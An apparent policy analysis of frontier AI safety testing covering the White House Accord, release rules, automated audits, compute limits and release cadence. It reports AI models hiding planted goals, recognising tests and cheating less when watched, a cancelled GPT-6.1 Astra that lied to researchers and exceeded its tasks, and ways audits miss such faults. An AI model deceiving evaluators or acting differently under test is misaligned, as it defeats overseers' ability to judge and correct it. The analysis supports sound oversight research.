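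The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026, is more specific about how a company should organise its safety work. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments:

1. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats.
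2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from both the internal team and the outside auditor.

The Accord's signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX. It therefore covers Meta's lab and xAI through large parent companies that can pay for auditors and have boards to oversee them. An independent lab that has not signed has no obligations under it. If a lab of 50 people signed, even a five-person checking team would take up a tenth of its staff, and a start-up whose board consists of founders and investors might have to recruit independent directors.

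The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording lets a company miss the date without breaking its promise.

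A larger gap is that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet all of its own deadlines and release several more models before an auditor had reported on any of them. The company also chooses its own auditor, which may make a frank report less likely.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also considered a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Without such a board, the companies judge their own compliance. The Accord leaves open the possibility that governments might later turn its measures into law. Investors, insurers or courts might also soon expect something like its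 four commitments from any frontier developer, including one that never signed.

### Which rules can delay a release?

Neither American state law requires an official to approve a model before release. Both mainly require disclosure, which can delay a launch only until the developer finishes its report. A small lab with little revenue has to report only a few basic facts. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments, so they need some results by release day, but the states do not set a minimum length or standard for the tests.

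SB 53 can still delay a large developer's release because it requires the developer to follow its own safety framework. If the framework says the company will not release a model until certain tests are complete, releasing it earlier breaks the law. How much this restricts a company depends on the framework's wording, since the Attorney General can enforce a firm limit but can do almost nothing with a promise to "consider" further safeguards. xAI's 2025 framework set no numerical limit for hacking, which left little to enforce on that risk. A company can also loosen its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a lab releasing models monthly could loosen a rule, release a model under the new one and explain the change afterwards.

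European rules go further. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter commits to hold back a model if it finds the systemic risks unacceptable, and the Act allows the Commission to restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. The developer still judges the risks first, and the Commission normally steps in only if it disagrees. A lab could avoid these rules by keeping its model out of Europe, but it would give up a very large market.

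The Seoul commitments also included a promise to hold back models, but no authority can enforce it. The White House Accord requires companies to fix the problems its checks find, but not necessarily before release. An auditor's warning could persuade a board to wait, but the auditor can't force it to.

An independent lab with little revenue that stayed out of Europe and signed no commitments could therefore release a frontier model as soon as it had published the short reports required by state law. A court could order it to stop under general laws such as those California is using against OpenAI, but the state would first have to learn of the danger. SB 53 does not require such a lab to publish any test results.

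## How much safety work can computing power do in place of people?

Computing power can run tests, attack a model and sort through the results, but it does little to shorten work that depends on scarce experts, human volunteers or living cells. The main safety tasks differ greatly in how much extra chips speed them up:

| Task | What more chips do | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Running benchmarks | Run thousands of exercises at once | The longest single exercise |
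| Automated red teaming | Try more attacks | Fixing whatever the attacks reveal |
| Behaviour audits run by models | Cover more scenarios | Confirming the findings |
| First reading of transcripts | Pick out the few that need a person | Reading those few |
| Expert red teaming | Very little | Specialists' working hours |
| Studies with human participants | Almost nothing | Recruitment, ethics approval, weeks of sessions |
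| Laboratory work | Almost nothing | Biology |
| Judging unclear results | Supply more data | Discussion among experienced staff |
| Repairing faults and retesting | Speed up retraining and the new tests | Finding the cause |

Benchmarks gain the most from computing power because each exercise is a separate job. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) describes a test of business tasks that used more than 3,500 hours of machine time, or about 147 days. The test finished in under two weeks because many machines worked in parallel.

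Even benchmarks take a minimum amount of time. In MLE-Bench, an OpenAI test, an AI agent enters 75 machine-learning competitions and gets 24 hours on one chip for each. A lab with 75 suitable chips can finish in a day, and having 100,000 would not make it faster.

A compute-rich lab can also avoid the common mistake of testing a model with too little compute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the usual limits on an agent's compute changes which tasks it can solve.

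### What automated tests cost

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives prices for many large evaluations. The 21,730 test runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 and covered nine models and nine benchmarks. One run per task isn't very reliable, since success on a customer-service benchmark can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent must succeed on all eight runs. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, or roughly $36,000 per model.

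Other tests cost more per model. PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 for a single pass. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely testing of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

Costs like these are a serious obstacle for a university but not for a lab with tens of thousands of chips. Meta's capital investments averaged about $340 million a day in the second quarter of 2026, more than a thousand times the cost of the repeated leaderboard. If such a lab skips automated tests, cost is probably not the reason.

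### How automated auditing works

In an automated audit, one model creates scenarios, the tested model responds, and another model scores the result. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool that does this in four stages.

Suppose a lab wants to know whether its new model encourages users' delusions. A researcher writes a description of the behaviour and may add some examples. A model works out what the behaviour would look like and why it matters, then writes detailed scenarios, each with a situation, an imaginary user and any software tools the tested model can use. Next, a model plays the user and makes up the tools' responses, adapting as the conversation goes on. Finally, a judge model reads each conversation and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

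The researcher's most important work is describing the behaviour precisely and checking a small batch of scenarios early on. After that, the lab can run thousands of conversations with little extra effort. Gupta and colleagues designed and generated tests for four behaviours in only a few days, and reported results for 16 models.

Bloom measures a behaviour that someone has already thought of. A related tool, Petri, explores more freely and collects conversations that look worrying for people to read. Automated red teaming works similarly, except that the first model is used to elicit a forbidden answer.

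Developers still use people alongside automated tools. Meta combined large-scale automated red teaming with outside testers and consultants who have decades of experience in biodefence (*Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, 2026).

### How well audits find known faults

To find out what an audit misses, researchers plant known faults in a model. Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models secret instructions to behave in ten odd ways, one at a time, and compared each with an ordinary Claude. Bloom ran 50 conversations with each version and distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did about as much as the altered one.

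They also scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both put the conversations in the same order. Agreement was closest for very low and very high scores. The result is good, but the sample is small, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying the mistakes of Claude models.

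In those tests, the tool had a specified target, and finding an unknown fault is much harder. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes an agent that tried to discover the hidden goal of a model trained to conceal it, a task the company had earlier given to human teams. One agent working alone succeeded 13% of the time. Agents often stuck to their first idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The extra compute partly made up for the agents' poor judgement, but they still failed more often than not.

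Another of Anthropic's agents held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it relied on a person to review the many possibly worrying transcripts it produced.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An investigator agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts, raised that to 58%.

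The improvement depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of audits when the models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared when the models had learned the behaviour from example conversations and were then trained more strongly not to confess. A lab can't know in advance which kind of fault its own model has.

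The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a current frontier model would probably do better. However, the targets were much weaker than current frontier models, which may hide faults more skilfully. These studies support using automated audits to find problems, but an audit that finds none is weak evidence that none exist.

### A biology trial that took eight weeks

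Computing power helps least with studies of human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half, chosen at random, could use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the rest had only the internet.

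Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group finished that task about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot.

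To pass the cell-growing task, participants had to keep a culture healthy through three successive rounds of growth, which more computing power can't speed up. More volunteers would have made the result clearer but wouldn't have produced it sooner.

Preparing the trial took longer than running it. METR (2026) reports that designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting the volunteers took four people's dedicated work for more than a year. Developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, within METR's estimated range for leading biology benchmarks ($0.4 million to $2.9 million). METR concludes that the main obstacle to more trials is finding skilled people, especially to run operations, rather than money.

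The trial was worth running because quicker methods had pointed to a different answer. OpenAI's o3 model had beaten 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. Their median forecast was that 27% of the trial's AI group and 12% of the other participants would finish.

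AI helps beginners much more when the work is all on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. That study also took time, as ten people without science backgrounds worked on its written tasks over two months. Another 47 people with scientific training did the programming tasks.

The laboratory trial is already out of date as a measure of danger. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon. A new trial would take weeks, so METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests used for each release are reliable. It limits this proposal to models whose developers can tighten the safeguards later.

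### Why ten times the compute does not make testing ten times faster

Suppose a lab's automated tests need 8,000 machine-hours, and its people then need 22 days for work that has to happen in sequence. With 20 machines, the tests take 400 hours, or about 17 days, and the whole process takes about 39 days. With 200 machines, the tests take 40 hours and the whole process takes about 24 days. Ten times the compute shortens the process by only about 39%, and no number of machines could bring it below 22 days.

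The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *p* of the original time goes to work that can run *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In this example, machine work takes 43% of the original 39 days, so *p* is 0.43, and *s* is 10. The whole process becomes about 1.6 times faster, and no amount of compute could make it more than about 1.8 times faster.

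A compute-rich lab starts near that limit. Going from 200 machines to 2,000 would save it another day and a half, while halving the human work would save 11 days. It would therefore gain far more from a few good testers than from more chips, as long as the testers could work in parallel.

The lab could also save time by starting some human work before the automated tests finish. Experts could attack an early version of the model, for example, although somebody would still have to test the safeguards on the final version.

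More automated testing can also create more work for people. If an audit produced 100,000 conversations and flagged 1% for human review, one person would need about four working weeks to read the flagged ones at ten minutes each. Ten times as many conversations would take ten people the same time, unless the lab set its software to flag a smaller share and accepted that it might miss more problems.

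### Could AI agents do the human part?

An optimist would reply that agents will soon take over the 22 days of human work. Agents can already write tests and do a first reading of the results, and they could look for the cause of a fault, repair a filter and test it again. A lab with plenty of chips could run hundreds of them day and night. If agents halved the human work in the example with 200 machines, the total would fall from 24 days to less than 13.

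Computing power can probably replace people in much routine safety work. Anthropic's evaluation-building agent designed, programmed and ran its own tests, and in 88% of attempts its test could distinguish a model with a planted behaviour from one without. It failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours, so a small lab could let agents build the easier tests and have its researchers work on the difficult ones.

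But agents can't replace the participants in a study of people. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a campaign to influence opinion. The model scored in the range the company associates with a higher level of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Running more simulations would not have shown how real people respond.

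A testing agent may also share the tested model's blind spots. Two models trained on similar text in similar ways may both fail to flag the same bad answer. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company audited the model using both Mythos Preview itself and the older Claude Opus 4.6. The two gave consistent results, with no sign that the new model favoured itself. *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, reports that both models scored a transcript less than 0.2 points higher out of 10 when told that Claude had written it.

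The auditors' agreement is reassuring about favouritism but less so about blind spots, because both were Claude models and would still have agreed if they had missed the same problem. Gupta and colleagues found that the choice of tester can greatly affect the results. For one planted trait, the altered and ordinary models differed by about six points when Claude Opus 4.1 ran the conversations, but by only about one point when GPT-5 did.

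A lab can reduce this risk by using auditors from several developers. It can easily afford this, but it may have to send an unreleased model's answers to a competitor. It also needs people to check a sample of the auditors' scores, especially when a new model behaves in ways that earlier ones did not.

### Models that recognise tests

Automated audits also become less informative when the model can detect that it is being tested. The usual check is to search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation", but a model may detect the test without mentioning it.

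*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and the newer Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11% to 2.3%. A lab that relied on those mentions would have concluded that the models were becoming less aware of being tested.

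Looking inside the model doesn't yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of tool that read a model's internal activity, but none reliably predicted the symbol, even though the researchers considered this an easy case.

Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when the models said they were being tested. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios when researchers suppressed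 signs of test awareness inside the model.

Training can make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to train models not to scheme (secretly pursue aims of their own). The training reduced covert behaviour but also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested.

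The newest models give more reason for concern. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment was small, took only a couple of days and used an unusually obvious hint, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

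*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports similar evidence from Anthropic's own audit. Awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

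More compute can't correct a test result that is wrong because the model recognized the test. If Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of 100 test runs, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, and 10,000 runs would reduce it to half a point. But if the model cheats 34% of the time when it sees no sign of a test, the extra runs only measure the 7% more precisely. To get closer to the true rate, researchers have to design tests that look like ordinary work, or watch the model during weeks of real use inside the company.

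## What does releasing more often do to safety testing?

Releasing more often leaves testers less time for each model. A lab that releases two models a year can let its own staff use each one for weeks and read the records of what the model did. A lab that releases one every month has about 18 working days per model, assuming 220 working days a year, and some tests take longer than that no matter how many chips the lab has. But a faster pace doesn't always reduce safety, because other industries have found that frequent, small releases can make failures rarer and easier to fix.

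### When testing takes longer than the gap between releases

Little's law, a basic result from the mathematics of queues, gives the average number of models that a lab has in testing at once:

models in testing = releases per month × months of testing per model

If full testing takes two months and the lab releases a model every month, its testers always have two models to work on. If it releases one every two weeks, they have four. However good the testers are, the lab can lower this number only by testing faster or releasing less often.

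If a lab's tests take longer than the gap between releases, it can start testing a model during training and finish while engineers build the next one. It can also reuse results from the previous model, release the new one to only a few customers, delay the launch, or skip some tests.

Overlapping the tests of successive models requires more testers. Delaying a launch or restricting access reduces sales, and managers will notice within days. Reusing old results or skipping tests causes no visible harm on launch day, so a lab under pressure will probably do that first. If nothing then goes wrong, managers may conclude that the tests were unnecessary.

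### How many testers would a lab need?

If fully testing one model takes 300 person-days, for example, and each tester works 220 days a year, four releases a year require 1,200 person-days of testing, or 5.5 full-time staff. Twelve releases require 16.4 staff. If the lab fully tests only four of the twelve models and gives the other eight a partial test of 60 person-days each, it needs 7.6 staff.

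| Releases in a year | Person-days | Staff needed | Share of a lab of 50 | Share of a lab of 100 | Share of a lab of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, all with full tests | 1,200 | 5.5 | 11% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| 12, all with full tests | 3,600 | 16.4 | 33% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 12, of which 8 with partial tests | 1,680 | 7.6 | 15% | 7.6% | 0.4% |

The 300 person-days are an assumption, and a lab that automated half of the work would need half as many people. But 300 is not a high estimate, because four people spent more than a year just preparing the biology trial with 153 volunteers, which is nearly three times as much work.

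Fully testing every model would occupy a very small share of a large lab's staff, but almost a sixth of the staff at a lab of 100 people and a third at a lab of 50. Partial tests need less than half as many people, so a small lab that releases often has a strong reason to use them, whether or not they are good enough.

The calculation also assumes that nothing goes wrong. Seventeen people running twelve full tests a year would have only 140 person-days to spare, less than half of what one full test takes. If one model failed and needed full testing again, the lab would have to delay the next release or cut a test. Testing is meant to find faults, so a lab should expect some failures and hire enough people to deal with them.

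### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but sometimes less than a week for newer models, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

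OpenAI's answer, in effect, was to automate testing. When a reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's new safety framework. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* said the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests had to become faster too. The company had built a growing set of automated evaluations, and experts would still carry out "deep dives" to check that these measured the right things.

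Automation can partly make up for shorter test periods. The length of a test period is a poor measure of how much testing took place, and a week of automated tests in 2025 may have covered more than a month of manual tests in 2022. But an expert needs about as long as before to understand a strange result, and a week leaves almost no time to fix a fault and retest the model. In-depth investigations would have to run on a slower schedule than the releases, so some models would reach the public after only automated tests.

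The same framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then publicly announce the adjustment. Even so, one lab that rushes its tests could give others a reason to relax theirs.

Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reports that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, although it had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish one for every major release. Google did not publish the first card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), until 16 April. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published* reports that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the six-page card "meager". Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

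Google had released the model as a preview and planned to publish a detailed report on each model family only once the family became generally available. But a preview can have many users, and it is as dangerous as a finished product with the same abilities. In the April card, Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". When Google updated the card on 9 May, the introduction no longer included that line.

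A longer report followed in late June, about three months after the launch. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes the company's defence that the model had undergone "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK's AI Security Institute. It may have, since a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. But during those three months, outsiders had to trust Google about most of the testing. If a lab released a model every month, a report three months late would describe a model the lab had already replaced twice.

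Google later published model cards on the day of release, for Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and for Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December, according to its *Model cards* page. It was releasing models quickly in that period too, so its pace alone doesn't explain the earlier delay.

### Faster releases in autumn 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the largest labs were releasing models about as often as any small lab. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). Another of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in October, while only selected users had access to it.

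Google's four releases in seven weeks don't show how long it tested each model. The European code of practice, which Google signed, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Seven weeks contain 35 business days, so giving each model 20 days would mean having 2.3 models in testing on average. Google may also have started testing before the seven weeks began, or used the code's exception for models similar to one already shown to be safe. At 300 person-days per model, four full tests in seven weeks would take about 34 people. Google has enough staff for that, but a lab of 50 would need two-thirds of its staff.

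OpenAI was also moving fast, releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna about three weeks later. It planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the launch. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September. The model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

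OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a lab can release models quickly and still stop a bad one. OpenAI tested the model before making a final decision and changed its plan because of the results, even though the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. This is only one case, and outsiders can't count the models that labs released but should have stopped.

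The decision also shows that a version number is a poor guide to risk. GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out at most two months after GPT-6 Astra, which had done well in OpenAI's alignment tests. A lab that had treated 6.1 as a minor update and reused the results for 6 could have released a model that lied to its developers.

OpenAI has said more than once that it is slowing down. In August, TechSpot reported that the company would slow development after its agents attacked Hugging Face and others, and that it was holding back Astra because of the model's hacking ability. That delay lasted weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The release dates partly support this: GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the gap between Astra versions grew to two or three months, compared with the one or two OpenAI had planned.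 That is still much faster than the industry's pace in 2023.

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's *AI policy window* calls for compatible international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Such rules would benefit OpenAI commercially by also holding back its rivals, but that isn't a reason to reject them.

### Why frequent releases can be safer

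The main argument for frequent releases is that each one changes less, which makes the cause of a problem easier to find. Suppose engineers make twelve changes to a model over a year. If they release all twelve together and the model starts misleading users, the cause could be any one of the changes or an interaction between any of the 66 pairs. If they release one change at a time, they can check the newest change first. It may still interact with earlier changes, but each release introduces only some of the 66 pairs.

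A small step is also easier to undo. If a new model misbehaves, the lab can switch its customers back to the previous one, which they were using a month earlier. Users of a model that comes out once a year may have to wait much longer for a fix. A lab also loses less by cancelling a release when another will follow soon. OpenAI lost a month or two by dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, while a lab with one launch a year would have lost a year's product and might have argued much harder that the test results were acceptable.

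Research on ordinary software supports some of this. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveys software teams every year about the main application they work on. It counts a release as a failure if the team has to reverse it or repair it urgently. For DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024), the researchers sorted the answers into groups of similar teams:

| Group | Time between releases | Releases that fail | Time to recover |
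|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Less than a day | 5% | Less than an hour |
| High | A day to a week | 20% | Less than a day |
| Medium | A week to a month | 10% | Less than a day |
| Low | One to six months | 40% | A week to a month |

The teams that released most often had the fewest failures per release, and the slowest teams had the most. But the medium group, which released less often than the high group, had half as many failures per release. DORA concluded that there may be no universal answer to whether more releases or fewer failures are better. A year later, DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 people, called the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, because the best teams do well on both.

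That conclusion goes further than a survey can support. Good automatic tests help a team both release often and avoid failures, so teams that release often can have fewer failures even if frequent releases do nothing to prevent them. A team with poor tests might do worse if it released more often without improving them. Respondents also judged their own teams, and most worked on software far less dangerous than a frontier model.

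A team with a lower failure rate can still have more failures if it releases more often. Elite teams release 182 times as often as low performers and fail an eighth as often per release, so they have about 23 times as many failures. This hardly matters for a shopping website, because elite teams also recover 2,293 times faster, and their users spend about 1% as much time with broken software. But recovery doesn't help once someone has used a model to make a pathogen or has downloaded published weights. For harm that a lab can't reverse, the total number of failures matters more than the speed of recovery.

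AI labs are also at the slow end of DORA's scale. A lab that releases a model every month is on the border between the medium and low groups, while most of the evidence for speed comes from teams that release every day. Those teams may change only a few lines of code at a time, which a colleague can read. A month of reinforcement learning changes billions of numbers in a model, too many and too obscure for anyone to check by reading, so the model's behaviour may change a lot even when the release notes are short.

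A small lab that relies on AI agents because it has few people could lose the benefit of small changes without noticing. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with a 7.2% fall in stability. Its researchers suspected that AI let people write more code at once, which made each change larger. By 2025, AI use was associated with faster delivery but still with more instability.

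### What deadlines did to drug reviews

A regular release schedule also gives testers a deadline, and American drug regulation provides rare evidence of how deadlines affect safety decisions. Before 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return set deadlines. The FDA now has six months to review drugs that meet an urgent need and, since 1997, ten months for most others.

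*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Withdrawals are rare, so the 5.5 estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 27.8.

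*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) extended the work to a longer period and again found that decisions piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. The paper uses data on the FDA's advisory committees to suggest that the damage happens late in the review, when officials may have settled whether the drug works but have too little time left to discuss its warnings and how doctors should manage its risks. An AI lab in a hurry could make the same mistake by finishing its capability tests and then rushing the safeguards.

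They also explain why a careful agency might rush. Everyone can see a missed deadline, and the penalty is quick and certain, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Safety staff at an AI lab are in much the same position when they ask for another two weeks.

The evidence is disputed. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli found clear errors in the 2012 data and argued that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and accounted for those explanations, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Two of the three had also signed the FDA's reply to the 2008 study, so they weren't neutral, but their objection is serious. Difficult drugs may be more likely both to reach the deadline, because they take longer to review, and to cause safety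 problems later.

Drug review is only loosely comparable to AI release. The FDA doesn't sell the drugs it reviews and can't change its deadlines, while an AI lab profits from an early launch but can move the date whenever it likes. The drug studies are a good reason to look closely at models that pass their final test the day before launch, but they are weak evidence that a fixed schedule by itself makes models more dangerous.

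### Testing during training

To keep up with frequent releases, a lab can start testing before training ends. Engineers save copies of a model as it trains, and software can run the same tests on each copy. If the model's scores on hacking tests rise quickly, the lab learns this weeks before launch and can begin work on safeguards.

The most dangerous models need early testing whatever the release schedule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. The company can only apply that rule if it tests models during training.

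Early test results become unreliable when training continues after the test, because the last stages often change how a model follows instructions, refuses requests and uses tools. Early tests can help testers decide what to check in the final version, but they can't replace testing it.

### Safety margins

A lab can also act before a model reaches a dangerous level. If it runs a full test only on every third release, it has to allow for how much the models might improve in between:

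score that requires action = limit − (largest likely gain per release × releases until the next full test)

Suppose the limit is 75%, like Meta's for simple hacking exercises. If no release has raised the score by more than six points and the next full test is three releases away, the lab should add the stronger safeguards at 57%. A model that scores 60% would get them now, although it is still well below the limit.

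The margin is too small if one model improves far more than the others did. Gemini 4 Carbon scored nine points above its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' general index, and three steps of that size would exceed a margin of 18 points by nine. Margins also fail on tests that have become too easy, because a score can't rise above 100%. A wide margin also makes a model refuse more legitimate requests before it is dangerous, so product managers will want to narrow it.

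### Partial retests

In a partial retest, the lab repeats only the tests whose results a change is most likely to affect. If engineers improved a model's programming ability, the lab would run the hacking tests first, and a biology expert might only need to check that the model's scores on automated biology tests have stayed the same. The lab should decide in advance how large a change in scores would require a full test.

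This saves a lot of work and is sensible when the lab knows what has changed, but it is risky when a change has effects that nobody tests for. If each minor release has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault that only a full test would catch, the chance of at least one such fault across the eight partly tested releases in the earlier calculation is 1 − 0.95^8, or about one in three. With a full test every third release, users could have the faulty model for two months before anyone finds out.

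The 5% is only an example, but a lab can estimate its own figure by fully testing a few minor releases and counting how many faults the partial test missed. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that every partial retest should include alignment tests, however small the update looks. Many of these tests are automated, so a lab with abundant computing power can easily run them each time.

### When is a full retest due?

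Some developers have based the timing of safety tests partly on effective compute, which is the compute used in training, adjusted for better methods. Using a training method that is twice as efficient counts as using twice the compute. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress from fine-tuning. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic set the threshold at a fourfold increase or six months of such progress.

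Whether frequent releases trigger a full test depends on which earlier model the lab compares them with. If each monthly release adds 30% to effective compute and the lab compares it with the last fully tested model, the sixth release passes the fourfold limit. If the lab compares each release only with the one before, the 30% increase never triggers the rule, and after twelve releases the model would have 23 times the effective compute of the last fully tested one.

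A rule based on compute can also miss an important change. A model may become much more dangerous without extra training if the lab gives it better tools or lets it work for a week instead of an hour. A time limit helps because it forces a full test even if the lab has misjudged its progress. But if the lab releases a model every month, a six-month limit still allows five releases between full tests.

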